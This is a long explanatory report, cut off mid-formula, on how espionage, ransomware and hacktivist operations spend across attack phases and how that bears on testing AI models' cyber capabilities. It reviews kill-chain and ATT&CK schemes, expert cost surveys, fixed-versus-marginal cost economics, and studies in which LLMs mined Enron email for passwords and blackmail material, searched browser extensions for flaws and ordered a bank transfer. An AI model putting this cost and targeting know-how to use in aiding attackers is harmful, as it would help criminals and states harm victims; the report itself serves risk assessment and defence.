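# How the costs of state espionage, ransomware and hacktivist operations differ by phase, and what that means for testing AI cyber capabilities

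## The phases of a cyber operation and the three kinds of attacker

A cyber operation is a deliberate attempt to break into, disrupt or steal from someone else's computer systems. Intelligence services run such operations to collect secrets, criminal groups to make money, and political activists to draw attention to a cause. Most operations go through similar phases, in which the attacker picks a target, prepares tools, gets into the target's systems, moves around inside them and then carries out the operation's purpose. The phases differ greatly in cost, and which ones are expensive depends on the attacker.

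AI developers now test whether their models could help people carry out cyberattacks, often measuring one skill at a time, such as finding a flaw in a program. If a new model makes one phase of an attack cheap, each attacker's gain depends on how much it was spending on that phase before. Comparing those gains requires a list of phases, a definition of cost and some account of what different attackers want.

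### The kill chain and ATT&CK

The best-known list of phases is the kill chain, which three analysts at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, adapted from US military targeting doctrine. They called it a chain because a break at any point stops the whole process. It has seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance: researching and choosing targets, for example by collecting email addresses from conference websites.
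2. Weaponization: packing malicious software together with an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) into something deliverable, such as a PDF.
3. Delivery: getting the package to the victim, typically by email attachment, website or USB stick.
4. Exploitation: triggering the code, through a software flaw or by fooling the user.
5. Installation: placing a backdoor on the victim's machine so that access lasts.
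6. Command and control: opening a channel from that machine back to the intruders, who can then work on it by hand.
7. Actions on objectives: doing what the operation was for, most often copying data out.

Hutchins and his co-authors built the model for defenders, around the idea that intruders reuse tools and servers because making new ones for each victim would cost more than the intrusion is worth. A defender who recognises the reused parts forces the intruders to replace them, which raises the cost of the next attempt. The paper's example is an exploit for a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The exploit is a large investment, and intruders waste it if they send it from infrastructure that the defender already blocks. By the same reasoning, an AI model that makes exploits cheaper does little for an intruder whose attempts keep failing at delivery or at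 command and control.

ATT&CK is a finer-grained scheme from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, describe it as a knowledge base of attacker behaviour drawn from real-world observations. It separates tactics, which are the attacker's goals, from techniques, which are the methods for reaching them. MITRE currently lists fifteen tactics for attacks on ordinary business networks:

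- Preparation: reconnaissance (gathering information for planning) and resource development (obtaining whatever else the operation needs).
- Entry: initial access (getting into the network) and execution (running malicious code).
- Movement: privilege escalation (gaining higher permissions), credential access (stealing account names and passwords), discovery (working out what the network contains) and lateral movement (going from machine to machine).
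- Keeping the foothold: persistence (holding on to access), command and control (communicating with compromised machines), stealth (passing for normal activity) and defense impairment (breaking the security tools themselves).
- Results: collection (gathering data of interest), exfiltration (stealing it) and impact (manipulating, interrupting or destroying systems and data).

Older studies count fourteen tactics because they predate April 2026, when MITRE split defense evasion into stealth and defense impairment (*Updates*, 2026). The split is useful for thinking about costs. An intruder who wants to stay in a network for years has to blend in with normal activity and leave the security tools running, whereas one who is about to announce the attack anyway can often switch them off.

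Microsoft points out that the kill chain, unlike ATT&CK, assumes a fixed order. Real intruders, however, skip stages and return to earlier ones. In 2017 Paul Pols, working with the security firm Fox-IT and Leiden University, combined the two schemes into a "unified kill chain" of eighteen stages.

### Seven headings for an attacker's costs

Attackers also have to do work that is not the subject of any of the seven kill-chain stages or fifteen ATT&CK tactics. A ransomware crew has to pay its staff and negotiate a ransom, an intelligence service needs analysts, and often linguists, to read what it has stolen, and activists need publicity. Both schemes probably lack a category for this work because they exist to help defenders detect and stop intrusions, and most of the work happens where the victim's security team cannot see it.

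Other writers have noticed parts of the gap. An article from AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics, argues that the kill chain omits how attackers gather intelligence about a breached system and move fluidly between steps after breaking in. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) offers a broader model. Hutchins, one of the kill chain's inventors, had moved to Meta by then. The new model has ten phases and starts earlier, with the acquisition of assets, according to Dark Reading's *Meta Proposes Revamped Approach to Online Kill Chain Frameworks*.

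For a comparison of costs, seven headings are enough. They follow the attacker's spending from the choice of a victim to the payoff.

| Cost heading | What the attacker pays for | Kill-chain stages | ATT&CK tactics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target selection | Finding victims worth attacking and learning about them | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
| Tooling | Malware, exploits, servers, false accounts | Weaponization | Resource development |
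| Access | Getting into the first machine | Delivery, exploitation | Initial access, execution |
| Spreading inside the network | Reaching the machines that matter, with the permissions to use them | Part of actions on objectives | Privilege escalation, credential access, discovery, lateral movement |
| Staying hidden | Keeping the foothold and escaping notice | Installation, command and control | Persistence, stealth, defense impairment, command and control |
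| Handling stolen data | Collecting it, copying it out, sorting and reading it | Part of actions on objectives | Collection, exfiltration (nothing for sorting and reading) |
| Payoff | Extortion or publicity | Part of actions on objectives (the damage only) | Impact (the damage only) |

The fit is inexact in places. Installation and command-and-control, for instance, help an intruder spread through the network as well as stay hidden. Wages have no separate row because each person's pay is part of the cost of the work they do.

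### Cost and cost profile

*Talking a different Language* (Derbyshire, Green and Hutchison, 2021) argues that attackers choose what to do partly by what it will cost them. *Anticipating Adversary Cost* (Derbyshire, 2022) draws on interviews and a practical attack scenario with people who attack systems professionally, and divides cost into time, finance and risk. This report uses similar categories but counts labour separately, so cost here means labour, money, time and exposure. Labour and time are separate because an intruder who waits months for the right moment uses a lot of time but does very little work. Exposure includes the chance of arrest or public blame, and the chance that defenders discover a tool or foothold and make it worthless. It is the hardest component to measure, and Derbyshire's framework puts figures only on time and finance.

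A cost profile shows how an operation's total cost is divided among its phases. One way to build a profile, developed by Haga in *Breaking the Cyber Kill Chain by Modelling Resource Costs*, is to list every resource the attacker must acquire, assign each one to a kill-chain stage and estimate its price. Another is to ask experts what each phase would cost them.

The profile matters because the saving from making a phase cheaper depends on that phase's share of the total cost. If a phase takes a share *s* of the total, and an AI model cuts the cost of that phase by a fraction *r*, the total falls by *s* × *r*. Suppose access accounts for 40% of attacker A's costs and 5% of attacker B's. A model that halves the cost of access would cut A's total by 20% and B's by 2.5%. Even a model that made access free would save B only 5%.

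This sum assumes that the attacker could already carry out every phase. An attacker who can neither write nor buy a working exploit is blocked, however small a share of the cost that step would be for an expert. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025), from a team at Google DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds of uplift, the improvement an attacker gains from using an AI system compared with working without it. Capability uplift lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, while throughput uplift lets attackers work faster and at a larger scale. Cost shares are therefore a fair guide to throughput uplift but a poor guide to capability uplift.

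Rodriguez and colleagues think that the main danger lies in phases that used to take a lot of money, time or skill, because those requirements have limited complex attacks to well-resourced actors. That seems right, but it leaves open which kind of attacker an assessor should consider when identifying those phases.

### Spies, extortionists and activists

State intruders work for a government, directly or through contractors. Hutchins and colleagues describe them as well-resourced and trained, running campaigns over several years that target sensitive economic, proprietary or national security information. A spying operation succeeds when its sponsor learns something useful, and it is more successful if the victim never finds out, because the sponsor can then keep collecting information. Some state operations steal little and instead maintain access to a network for possible sabotage later,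 which is called pre-positioning. In both cases, discovery can end the access and expose tools that the same service is using elsewhere.

Ransomware crews break into organisations, lock their files, often steal copies, and demand payment to restore the files or keep the copies private. A crew succeeds when it receives a ransom it can spend. It needs to stay hidden only until it is ready to make its demand, and it doesn't need to understand most of what it has stolen, so long as the victim fears publication. It usually doesn't need a particular victim either, so if one company is hard to break into, it can try another that is able to pay. The cost of each additional victim therefore matters to a ransomware crew in a way it doesn't to an intelligence service ordered to get into one ministry.

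Hacktivists attack for a political or social cause. They deface websites, publish stolen documents, or flood a site with traffic until it stops responding, which is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. They want attention, so a brief outage at a well-known institution can count as a success even if it does little lasting harm. An attack that nobody hears about has failed, even if it worked technically. Hacktivists may well hide their identities, but they have no reason to hide the attack.

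### How assessments of AI models work

An assessment of what an AI model could do for attackers starts from a threat model, which is a set of assumptions, stated or not, about who attacks, whom, with what resources and why. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its guidance, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), says that a scenario should specify the attacker, the weaknesses and techniques involved, the kill-chain stages and the likely damage. Assessors then look for the stages where a model's help would matter most. They divide the work into sub-capabilities, skills they can test separately, such as moving between machines or sorting stolen files.

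The most common test is a capture-the-flag challenge, a small security puzzle in an isolated environment where the model has to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, usually by exploiting a weakness. Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that is now well out of date, on fifty unpublished challenges. It was allowed thirty steps on each, with one typed command per step, and solved eleven. It succeeded on 40% of the operational-security tasks, which involved avoiding detection and attribution, but on only about 6% of the tasks in exploiting vulnerabilities. Taken at face value, those results would matter more to an intruder who needs help staying hidden than to one who needs help getting in. But the team suspects that the operational-security tasks were easier partly because they required fewer long sequences of exact commands, in which case the gap reflects the form of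 the test as well as the model's skill. Capture-the-flag challenges in general also give the model a clear goal, which a real attacker may not have, and where solutions have been published, they may have been in the model's training data.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which an AI agent, a model that can use tools and act over many steps, has to combine several skills. It might start on one machine, find passwords, move to other machines and reach a target. This is closer to a real intrusion than a single puzzle is, and it can reveal that a model good at such puzzles fails in a long operation. The Frontier Model Forum warns that ranges may contain no defenders. An agent that is easy to detect can then score as well as a stealthy one, so the score would be weak evidence of the ability to stay hidden, which is the skill state intruders need most.

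Controlled trials measure uplift most directly. Researchers give one group an AI system and another group the usual resources, such as a search engine, and compare how well they carry out the same security task. The participants represent a particular kind of attacker, whether or not the researchers intend it, so a trial with beginners can show that a model brings new people into the field but not whether it would help an experienced crew. The Frontier Model Forum finds that developers' published risk thresholds also concentrate on low-skilled actors and generally do not discuss highly skilled, well-resourced ones, although Microsoft's highest threshold does mention a "well-resourced and expert actor".

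Tests also cover some kinds of cost far better than others. The Frontier Model Forum lists the skills currently under test as reconnaissance, social engineering (deceiving people into giving up access or information), writing malicious code, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, using security tools, and operating inside networks. The list doesn't include reading through stolen files, negotiating or seeking publicity. Attackers have already tried using AI for some of these untested tasks. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. Their examples include identifying sensitive documents in large data stores and brainstorming a public-relations campaign. The catalogue records attempts, so it cannot establish how much the attackers gained.

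## What experts estimate each phase costs

AI may be most dangerous where it makes an expensive phase of an attack cheap, which Rodriguez and colleagues call a cost collapse. Finding a zero-day, for instance, can take specialists months, and a model that automated much of the search would cut both the time and the expert labour. To judge the size of such a change, an assessor needs to know what each phase costs without AI. In *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, Google DeepMind's summary of the work, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) recommend concentrating on the bottlenecks where AI could most disrupt an attack's traditional costs.

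To track such changes, Rodriguez and colleagues propose a measure modelled on the way statisticians track inflation by pricing a basket of goods that a typical household buys. An assessor would choose a set of typical attacks, estimate how far a model cuts the cost of their bottlenecks, and combine the savings into one score, perhaps giving more weight to common or critical attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adapts its diagram of the attack chain from the same paper.

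### Thirteen attacks, priced by ten experts

The team asked ten of Google's own offensive-security experts, who attack systems professionally to find their weaknesses, for baseline estimates. For each kill-chain phase of thirteen historical attacks, the experts estimated the human-days of work and the direct expenses required. These estimates went through peer review. The team converted the days into money at a salary of $500,000 a year, or about $2,000 per working day, and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's resources.

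Weaponization was the most expensive phase, with an average share of 35.94% and an average cost of $206,700. That would pay for about five months of one expert's work if it all went to labour. Reconnaissance came second at 19.20%, and actions on objectives third at 17.60%. The other four phases were, in descending order, exploitation, delivery, command and control, and installation. Together they took about 27%, if the seven shares add up to 100%.

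The ranking changes when phases are compared by average dollar cost. Actions on objectives cost $525,000 on average, two and a half times as much as weaponization, although its average share of an attack's cost was half as large. This is because the most expensive attack dominates an average in dollars, while an average of percentages weights every attack equally.

### What one espionage case does to the average

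The expensive attack is SolarWinds, the operation discovered in 2020 in which Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in a software company's updates to reach its customers. Excluding it lowers the average cost of actions on objectives from $525,000 to $16,500, and the phase's average share from 17.60% to 11.00%, barely above the threshold for a bottleneck.

One case can shift these averages this much partly because the sample size, *n*, is the number of attacks, which is at most thirteen. Asking more experts about the same attacks would not raise it. If all thirteen count equally in the figures for actions on objectives, SolarWinds alone must have cost about $6.6 million in that phase (13 × $525,000 − 12 × $16,500), and the phase must have made up about 97% of its total (13 × 17.60 − 12 × 11.00). If fewer attacks lie behind the averages, both numbers are lower, but SolarWinds is still far above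 the rest.

On the same assumption, an AI model that halved the cost of actions on objectives would cut the total cost of the SolarWinds attack by about 48% and that of the other twelve attacks by an average of 5.5%. SolarWinds raises the average across all thirteen attacks to 8.8%.

The choice of cases also limits what the survey can show about criminals and activists. Only one of the thirteen, the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service, was the work of a criminal ransomware crew, and none was a hacktivist operation. WannaCry and NotPetya also displayed ransom demands in 2017, but the US and British governments attribute the first to North Korea and the second to Russia's military. Famous attacks are also a poor sample of ordinary ones, because they became famous by doing unusual damage.

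Measuring inflation involves the same problem, since a pensioner and a student buy different things and so face different rates. An assessor worried about ransomware needs a basket of ransomware attacks, which the survey can contribute.

### The standard attacker

The experts estimated what it would take a median Google expert to repeat the attack, not what the real attackers had spent. Rodriguez and colleagues standardized the worker so that the attacks would be comparable. Otherwise, a difference between two estimates might reflect only the experts' guesses about who the attackers were, how skilled they were and what they earned. This choice is sensible for ranking the difficulty of technical work, but less suitable for comparing spies, extortionists and activists, because it removes several of the differences between them.

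The survey's use of a common wage distorts each phase's share of the total cost unless every cost is labour. If an attack takes fifty days of work in one phase and a $20,000 purchase in another, the purchase is 17% of the total for a crew whose members earn $2,000 a day, but 67% for one whose members earn $200. For poorly paid attackers, the survey's salary therefore overstates the share of phases that are mostly labour and understates the share of phases that involve purchases.

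Real attackers also pay others for work that the standard expert would do personally. A ransomware affiliate may buy access to a network from an initial access broker, so that a single fee replaces the labour of several phases. That fee could be higher or lower than the cost of the expert's labour, and an estimate in human-days isn't enough to tell which.

The third difference is that repeating an attack is a project with an end, while a state service may pay for servers, false identities and trained staff for years, including years when it steals nothing of value. Someone repeating a known attack also knows what worked, so they don't have to pay for the failed attempts that came before it. The survey leaves out the cost of exposure as well. All these omissions probably make the survey least accurate for long spying operations, although its most expensive case is one of those operations.

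### Pricing the attacker's alternatives

Haga's resource model, developed further with Meland and Sindre in 2020, keeps some of the detail that is lost by assuming a standard expert. For each kill-chain stage, the analyst draws a tree. Its first branches show every resource the attacker needs for that stage, which may be skills, physical equipment, software or services, small indivisible items such as a password, or actions such as bribery. Each resource then branches into alternative ways of obtaining it, such as buying, stealing or bribing, each with its own price range. The attacker needs only one of these alternatives for each resource.

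The total is also a range. If *a*ⱼ is the lowest price of the cheapest way to obtain resource *j*, and *b*ⱼ is the highest price of the most expensive way, the attack costs between Σ*a*ⱼ and Σ*b*ⱼ, summed over every resource in all seven stages. A good estimate can still have a wide range, because a crude attacker and a careful one may both be able to carry out the attack at very different prices.

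Their worked example is an attack on a ship's electronic chart display, which shows the crew where the vessel is. Norwegian researchers had demonstrated such an attack in cooperation with the navy but had published no costs, so Haga and the co-authors estimated them. In the reconnaissance stage, the attacker might buy a real display unit for $10,000 to $30,000 or use much cheaper software. Delivery was a significant cost because the display had no connection to outside networks, so someone had to reach the ship's bridge or bribe an insider. Delivery ranked only fifth of seven in Google's survey, but the most expensive phase can change depending on whether the target is connected to a network.

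The model also distinguishes between types of attacker. The team first tried to match an attack's total cost to each type's wealth, but this worked poorly because the richest attacker is not always the most likely. They replaced this method with rules that exclude attackers who lack the money, time, skill or access, or who would not break the law. Their typical hacktivist is highly motivated but has minimal technical skill, so the rules exclude this attacker from any attack that needs more skill, regardless of cost.

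These gains come with even weaker data. The analyst makes up the price ranges, and eight security professionals tested whether the tool was usable, which is little evidence that its numbers were right. Each alternative also has a confidence value between 0 and 1. The method averages these values for each resource and multiplies the averages, so a detailed model looks worse than a sketchy one. For example, twenty resources at 0.9 each give an overall confidence of 0.12. The team accepts this and considers the value useful mainly for comparing attacks. They recommend the model for specific attacks with few alternatives, not for a broad category with many ways in.

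Risk modellers face a related difficulty with probabilities. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives two estimates of how often an AI-assisted attack would compromise a whole network. Multiplying the success rates of each phase gives 8.4%, while test evidence on complete attacks, for a model at the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives 60%. The paper leaves the sevenfold gap as an open question. Modest errors in each phase could produce it. Across seven phases, a 93% success rate per phase gives about 60% overall, and a 70% rate gives about 8%. Costs are added rather than multiplied, so a cost survey is less sensitive to such errors, but an estimate built from phases still needs checking against whole operations.

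### Expensive phases and rate-limiting steps

Even exact cost estimates would not be enough to predict how many more attacks to expect. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Attack Chain Analyses* starts by asking why, if attackers carry out a thousand attacks a week, they don't carry out two thousand. Something must be limiting the number. One possibility is a rate-limiting step, which the institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* defines in terms of diminishing returns. For example, an attacker assembling a network of hijacked devices eventually runs out of devices that are easy to hijack. The other possibility is a thermostatic effect, a reaction that grows with the number of attacks, such as police action or better defences.

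On this view, a better AI model will greatly increase attacks only if it helps with every rate-limiting step, there is no important thermostatic effect, and defenders gain less from the same advance. This is stricter than the arithmetic of cost shares, in which reducing the cost of any phase saves the attacker something. Which applies depends on whether the attacker can move resources between phases. If the same people write the phishing messages and explore the network, an hour saved on messages can be spent exploring. If exploring requires a specialist the crew cannot replace, the saved hour achieves little.

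The institute's analysis of targeted phishing, in which attackers write to each victim individually, shows how far the two approaches can diverge.

| Kill-chain phase | Google's survey: rank and average share | Targeted phishing, according to Golden Gate Institute for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance | 2nd, 19.20% | Identifying targets: bottleneck |
| Weaponization | 1st, 35.94% | Setting up infrastructure: no bottleneck |
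| Delivery | 5th | Deceiving the victim: bottleneck |
| Exploitation | 4th | First compromise: no bottleneck |
| Installation | 7th | No matching step |
| Command and control | 6th | No bottleneck |
| Actions on objectives | 3rd, 17.60% | Moving between machines, gaining permissions, finding and extracting data: all bottlenecks; making money from it: depends |

The columns match only roughly, and the institute's list has no separate step for writing malware. Still, the disagreement over preparation makes sense. An attacker sets up infrastructure once for many attacks, so it can be expensive without limiting their number. Writing exploits is similar. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) counts reverse engineering, building the exploit and checking that it works as fixed costs. The survey estimates the cost of one repetition of each attack, so fixed costs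 make up a larger share of the total than they would over many repetitions.

In the last row, three of the institute's bottlenecks fall within a single phase of the survey, actions on objectives. A test designer can't tell from that phase's 17.60% share of the cost whether to test movement between machines or the search for valuable files, and the answer differs between espionage and extortion.

None of the survey's thirteen cases is a hacktivist distributed denial-of-service attack. For attacks of this type, the institute expects AI to make little difference to simple floods of traffic, which depend on a supply of easily hijacked machines and on unprotected victims. It expects more growth in attacks that imitate real visitors to a website, because attackers have to tailor them to each site and AI could do the tailoring. Some of the analysis assumes that the attacker wants a ransom, so it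 does not fully apply to activists.

Golden Gate Institute for AI calls the Google DeepMind study far more comprehensive than its own, but objects that the study omits how attackers and defenders adjust to each other, and "softer" work such as money laundering. Both objections are fair, and experts raised a point similar to the first in a ransomware workshop for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Participants said technical work such as writing exploits takes the most time, but some doubted that crews would want to carry out many more attacks if the attacks drew attention.

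The institute itself offers less evidence. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *AI and Cybersecurity* describes the project as an "early, partial draft", written with the security expert Carey Nachenberg and a panel of specialists. Its tables give judgements without figures. Its forecasts are arranged by levels of AI, starting with GPT-4, and are now more dated than its method.

Directing a whole operation may also have a cost that belongs to no single phase, and ten experts pricing an attack phase by phase would have had no obvious place to enter it. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related misuse and concluded that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones. The finding covers only people the company caught, but it fits the cost-collapse argument, because where AI supplies the technical skill, the ability to direct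 a whole operation remains scarce.

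## The cost of one more victim

Google's experts estimated the cost of one repetition of each attack, but most attackers use the same tools against several victims. A crew that spends months finding a software flaw does that work once, but if it has to explore each victim's network by hand, it repeats that work every time. An AI model could reduce the cost of either kind of work, with different effects on who gets attacked.

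### Fixed and marginal cost

Let *F* be the fixed cost, which the attacker pays once however many victims follow, and *m* the marginal cost, which is what one additional victim costs. Attacking *n* victims then costs

*C*(*n*) = *F* + *m*·*n*

in total, or *F*/*n* + *m* per victim on average. Once the attacker has spent *F*, it has no bearing on whether to go after one more victim. That attack pays when

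*p*·*v* > *m*,

where *p* is the chance of success and *v* is the value gained. For an extortionist, success means receiving money, so *p* has to allow for victims who refuse to pay. For a state, *v* is intelligence or leverage. These have no market price, but an intelligence service still has to judge whether a ministry's email is worth the staff it would tie up. *F* matters earlier, when the attacker decides whether to begin at all, because the whole campaign has to be worth more than *C*(*n*).

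The three operations in this table are invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Operation | *F* | *m* | *n* | Average cost per victim | Average if *F* halves | Average if *m* halves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mass campaign | $1,000,000 | $50 | 2,500 | $450 | $250 | $425 |
| Hands-on extortion | $20,000 | $15,000 | 20 | $16,000 | $15,500 | $8,500 |
| Espionage | $2,000,000 | $400,000 | 5 | $800,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 |

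Halving the fixed cost lowers the average cost per victim by 44% for the mass campaign but only 3% for the extortion crew. Halving the marginal cost lowers it by 6% for the mass campaign and 47% for the extortion crew. Either change lowers the spies' average by 25%, because with five victims their fixed cost per victim happens to equal their marginal cost.

An AI model that finds flaws or writes exploits would therefore be most useful to mass campaigns such as MOVEit in 2023, in which criminals used one flaw against thousands of organisations. A model that explores networks or negotiates with victims would be more useful to the extortion crew. The benefit also depends on the campaign's size, because fixed cost is the larger part of the average cost per victim only while *n* is below *F*/*m*, which is 20,000 victims for the invented mass campaign. If that campaign reached 100,000 victims,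 its average cost would be $60 per victim, including $50 of marginal cost, so a cheaper exploit would save it little.

Lowering *m* also changes which victims are worth attacking, which the averages don't show. If the extortion crew succeeds one time in ten, it breaks even on victims worth $150,000 each. Halving *m* lowers that threshold to $75,000 and exposes smaller organisations. Halving *F* doesn't change the threshold, although it might allow new crews to start that couldn't afford to before. Treating *m* as constant is crude, since attackers tend to take the easiest victims first and pay more for later ones.

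### Why most people never meet a tailored attack

Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, used a similar model to explain why so few internet users are harmed each year, although many neglect basic precautions. He distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost grows more slowly than the number of people attacked, from non-scalable ones, whose cost doubles when that number doubles. In the linear model, this distinction is a matter of degree. Doubling the number of victims would raise the total cost of the invented mass campaign by 11%, the espionage operation by 50% and the extortion by 94%.

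Herley gives the example of a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. If it only broke even, it also cost about $2,800. For the same money, an attacker who spent an hour on each person, at the minimum wage, could reach 386 people. To match the spammer's earnings, this attacker would have to make about 900,000 times as much per person as the spammer made per email, through a higher success rate, more valuable victims or both.

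A better success rate alone is very unlikely to be enough. In an experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalised ones fooled 72%, only 4.5 times as many. The attacker also has to choose people who are worth far more than average, which is possible only if value is concentrated in a few people and the attacker can see who they are. Wealth and fame are concentrated in this way, so *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* predicts that targeted attackers will ignore nearly everyone.

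In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) use this to dispute the common idea that security is only as good as its weakest link. An attacker with one target can look for that person's weakest point, but an attacker with millions of targets earns the average return, which depends on the defences of the whole population. A dog's name might occasionally open its owner's bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than those accounts would yield. Careless people may therefore be safe from an attack that would work on them, because it would lose money on everyone else.

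Attacking the wrong targets also costs money. In an example from Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), one person in 10,000 is a profitable target, and the attacker needs one attack in twenty to succeed. The attacker must therefore find a visible feature that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among other people. According to figures Herley cites, mammograms come back positive only about 14.5 times as often for people with cancer as for people without it, despite decades of work on the test. An attacker who can't find such a distinctive feature has to be far more selective, and so misses most of the profitable targets.

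Getting in is also only part of the marginal cost for an attacker who wants money. A thief with a stolen bank password needs a person, called a money mule, to pass the funds on before the bank reverses the transfer, and each mule can be used for only one or two transfers. Herley concludes that the supply of mules, rather than passwords, limits this kind of theft. An attacker who only wants acknowledgement can stop after taking a few screenshots or defacing a web page.

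These are mostly theoretical arguments with illustrative numbers, and some of the numbers are out of date because cryptocurrency has made it easier for extortionists to get paid. The prediction that tailored attacks will be rare depends on tailoring being expensive.

### When a language model does the tailoring

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argues that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, could make it cheap to tailor an attack to each victim. Attackers have had to choose between putting great effort into one valuable target, such as a bank, and using the same simple attack on millions of people. An LLM can read a victim's files and adapt to what it finds, so an attacker might be able to tailor attacks to that many people.

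In their model, a criminal's profit is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building an exploit. This is the fixed-and-marginal model with *m* already subtracted from the profit per victim. They expect LLMs to change both the fixed cost and the profit per victim. Cheaper searches for flaws would lower *F*, so programs with few users would become worth attacking. Automated reading would make it affordable to look for whatever a particular victim would pay most to keep private, which would raise *v* without raising *m* much.

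The team tested how well an LLM could find passwords in half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of the energy company Enron. A conventional tool for spotting sensitive data found just over 300 passwords, and slightly under 70% of the items it flagged were correct. The LLM found more than 600, with over 95% correct. The conventional tool cost $1.50 to run and the LLM cost $60 to $100, so the team estimated that the LLM was worth using if a password was worth more than 40 cents.

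Finding material for blackmail was harder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each employee's mail and described the people they wrote to, and it correctly identified a married man's affair with a coworker. It was the only model that did so reliably. Running it on all 150 mailboxes would have cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per employee. A blackmailer who found only one usable secret would need to make several thousand dollars from it to break even.

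The search for flaws had a similar result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet examined 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users, for $270. It reported 54 possible vulnerabilities, of which the researchers confirmed 19 by hand, three of them severe. Each severe flaw therefore cost $90 to find, excluding the cost of the human checking and of developing a working exploit. Models at the time couldn't reliably produce one. The team judged this unprofitable. Acting inside a victim's account was much cheaper. In a simulated attack, a model spent about $3 working through a bank's website to order a $500 transfer, though the real bank would have asked for a second confirmation before paying a new recipient.

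Carlini and colleagues' argument therefore depends largely on prices continuing to fall, and so far they have. GPT-4o mini was over 100 times cheaper than GPT-4 had been at launch, and better at finding the Enron passwords. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) reports that the price of a million output tokens (words or parts of words) fell from $60 to $8 in five months between two of OpenAI's reasoning models. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) lists GPT-5.4 mini at $0.75 per million input tokens. The bank experiment used about a million input tokens, so it would now cost around 75 cents if GPT-5.4 mini could do the job.

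*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) later tested five models on writing phishing emails tailored with information about real people's lives from social media, and puts the cost at $0.002 to $0.004 per email. That is about two to four thousand times cheaper than Herley's hour of minimum-wage work, but still too expensive for his spammer, who could afford to spend less than $0.00002 per email on personalisation. Tailoring all 350 million emails at $0.002 each would cost $700,000, and a 4.5-fold improvement would raise the campaign's income only to about $12,600.

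At these prices, LLMs are thus unlikely to make everyone a target of tailored attacks. They help criminals most with the many people who are worth more to them than a spam recipient but less than an hour of their time. If a successful email is worth $1,000, one additional success in about 300,000 emails covers the cost of writing them at $0.003 each. That price doesn't include finding the personal information, getting past spam filters or turning a click into money.

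*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) argues that LLMs would make smaller extortion victims profitable by removing the need for skilled staff. Its prototype, in which an LLM directs the attack and writes code as it goes, cost about $0.70 per run at GPT-5's prices. A shift toward smaller victims is plausible, since a fall in *m* has that effect in the economic model. But the $0.70 covers only the LLM's tokens, and a real extortionist also has to obtain access and collect the ransom. If those two steps cost the invented crew $5,000 of its $15,000 per victim, free AI labour for everything else would still leave the marginal cost at $5,000.

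### Costly crimes and wide state campaigns

Criminals don't always attack many victims cheaply, so a high marginal cost doesn't by itself distinguish a state from a criminal group. Carlini and colleagues assume a criminal group that wants cheap, indiscriminate attacks, and ransomware is their main example. That assumption fits programs that lock home computers automatically, but not crews that work through a company's network by hand. *Ransomware 3.0* describes traditional campaigns as needing teams of operators, and says that gangs had come to prefer high-profile targets to volume. A crew like that can spend more on its next victim than on everything it prepared in advance.

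States sometimes compromise many organisations and choose afterwards which ones to spy on. In the SolarWinds operation, Russia's foreign intelligence service spent heavily before it could spy on any of the company's customers. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reports that the intruders had had access to its systems for at least nine months by October 2019, when they tested whether they could insert code into its Orion software. According to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, they began inserting the real backdoor in February 2020, and customers could download infected updates from late March to early June. This preparation was a fixed cost. Each additional recipient cost the Russians almost nothing, because SolarWinds distributed the updates.

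Nearly 18,000 SolarWinds customers could have received an infected update, and press reports sometimes gave this as the number hacked. The company estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100, or at most about one in 180. The larger figure counts downloads, so it includes customers who never installed the update and others who installed it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor couldn't contact the intruders' command server. Only a very small proportion of the servers that were online showed any communication with it.

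The company based its estimate on a sample of network records, and it had an interest in reporting a low number. But the US government's count was similar. The White House said in February 2021 that the hackers had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, as MeriTalk reported. The two counts may not cover the same victims, since the intruders also used techniques other than the Orion backdoor.

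GAO's account explains how the intruders chose. The backdoor lay dormant for about two weeks, then gathered information about the system it was on and sent it back. The intruders used this to decide whether to go further, and they selected customers of high intelligence value. An operation like this has two marginal costs:

*C* = *F* + *m*₁·*N* + *m*₂·*n*,

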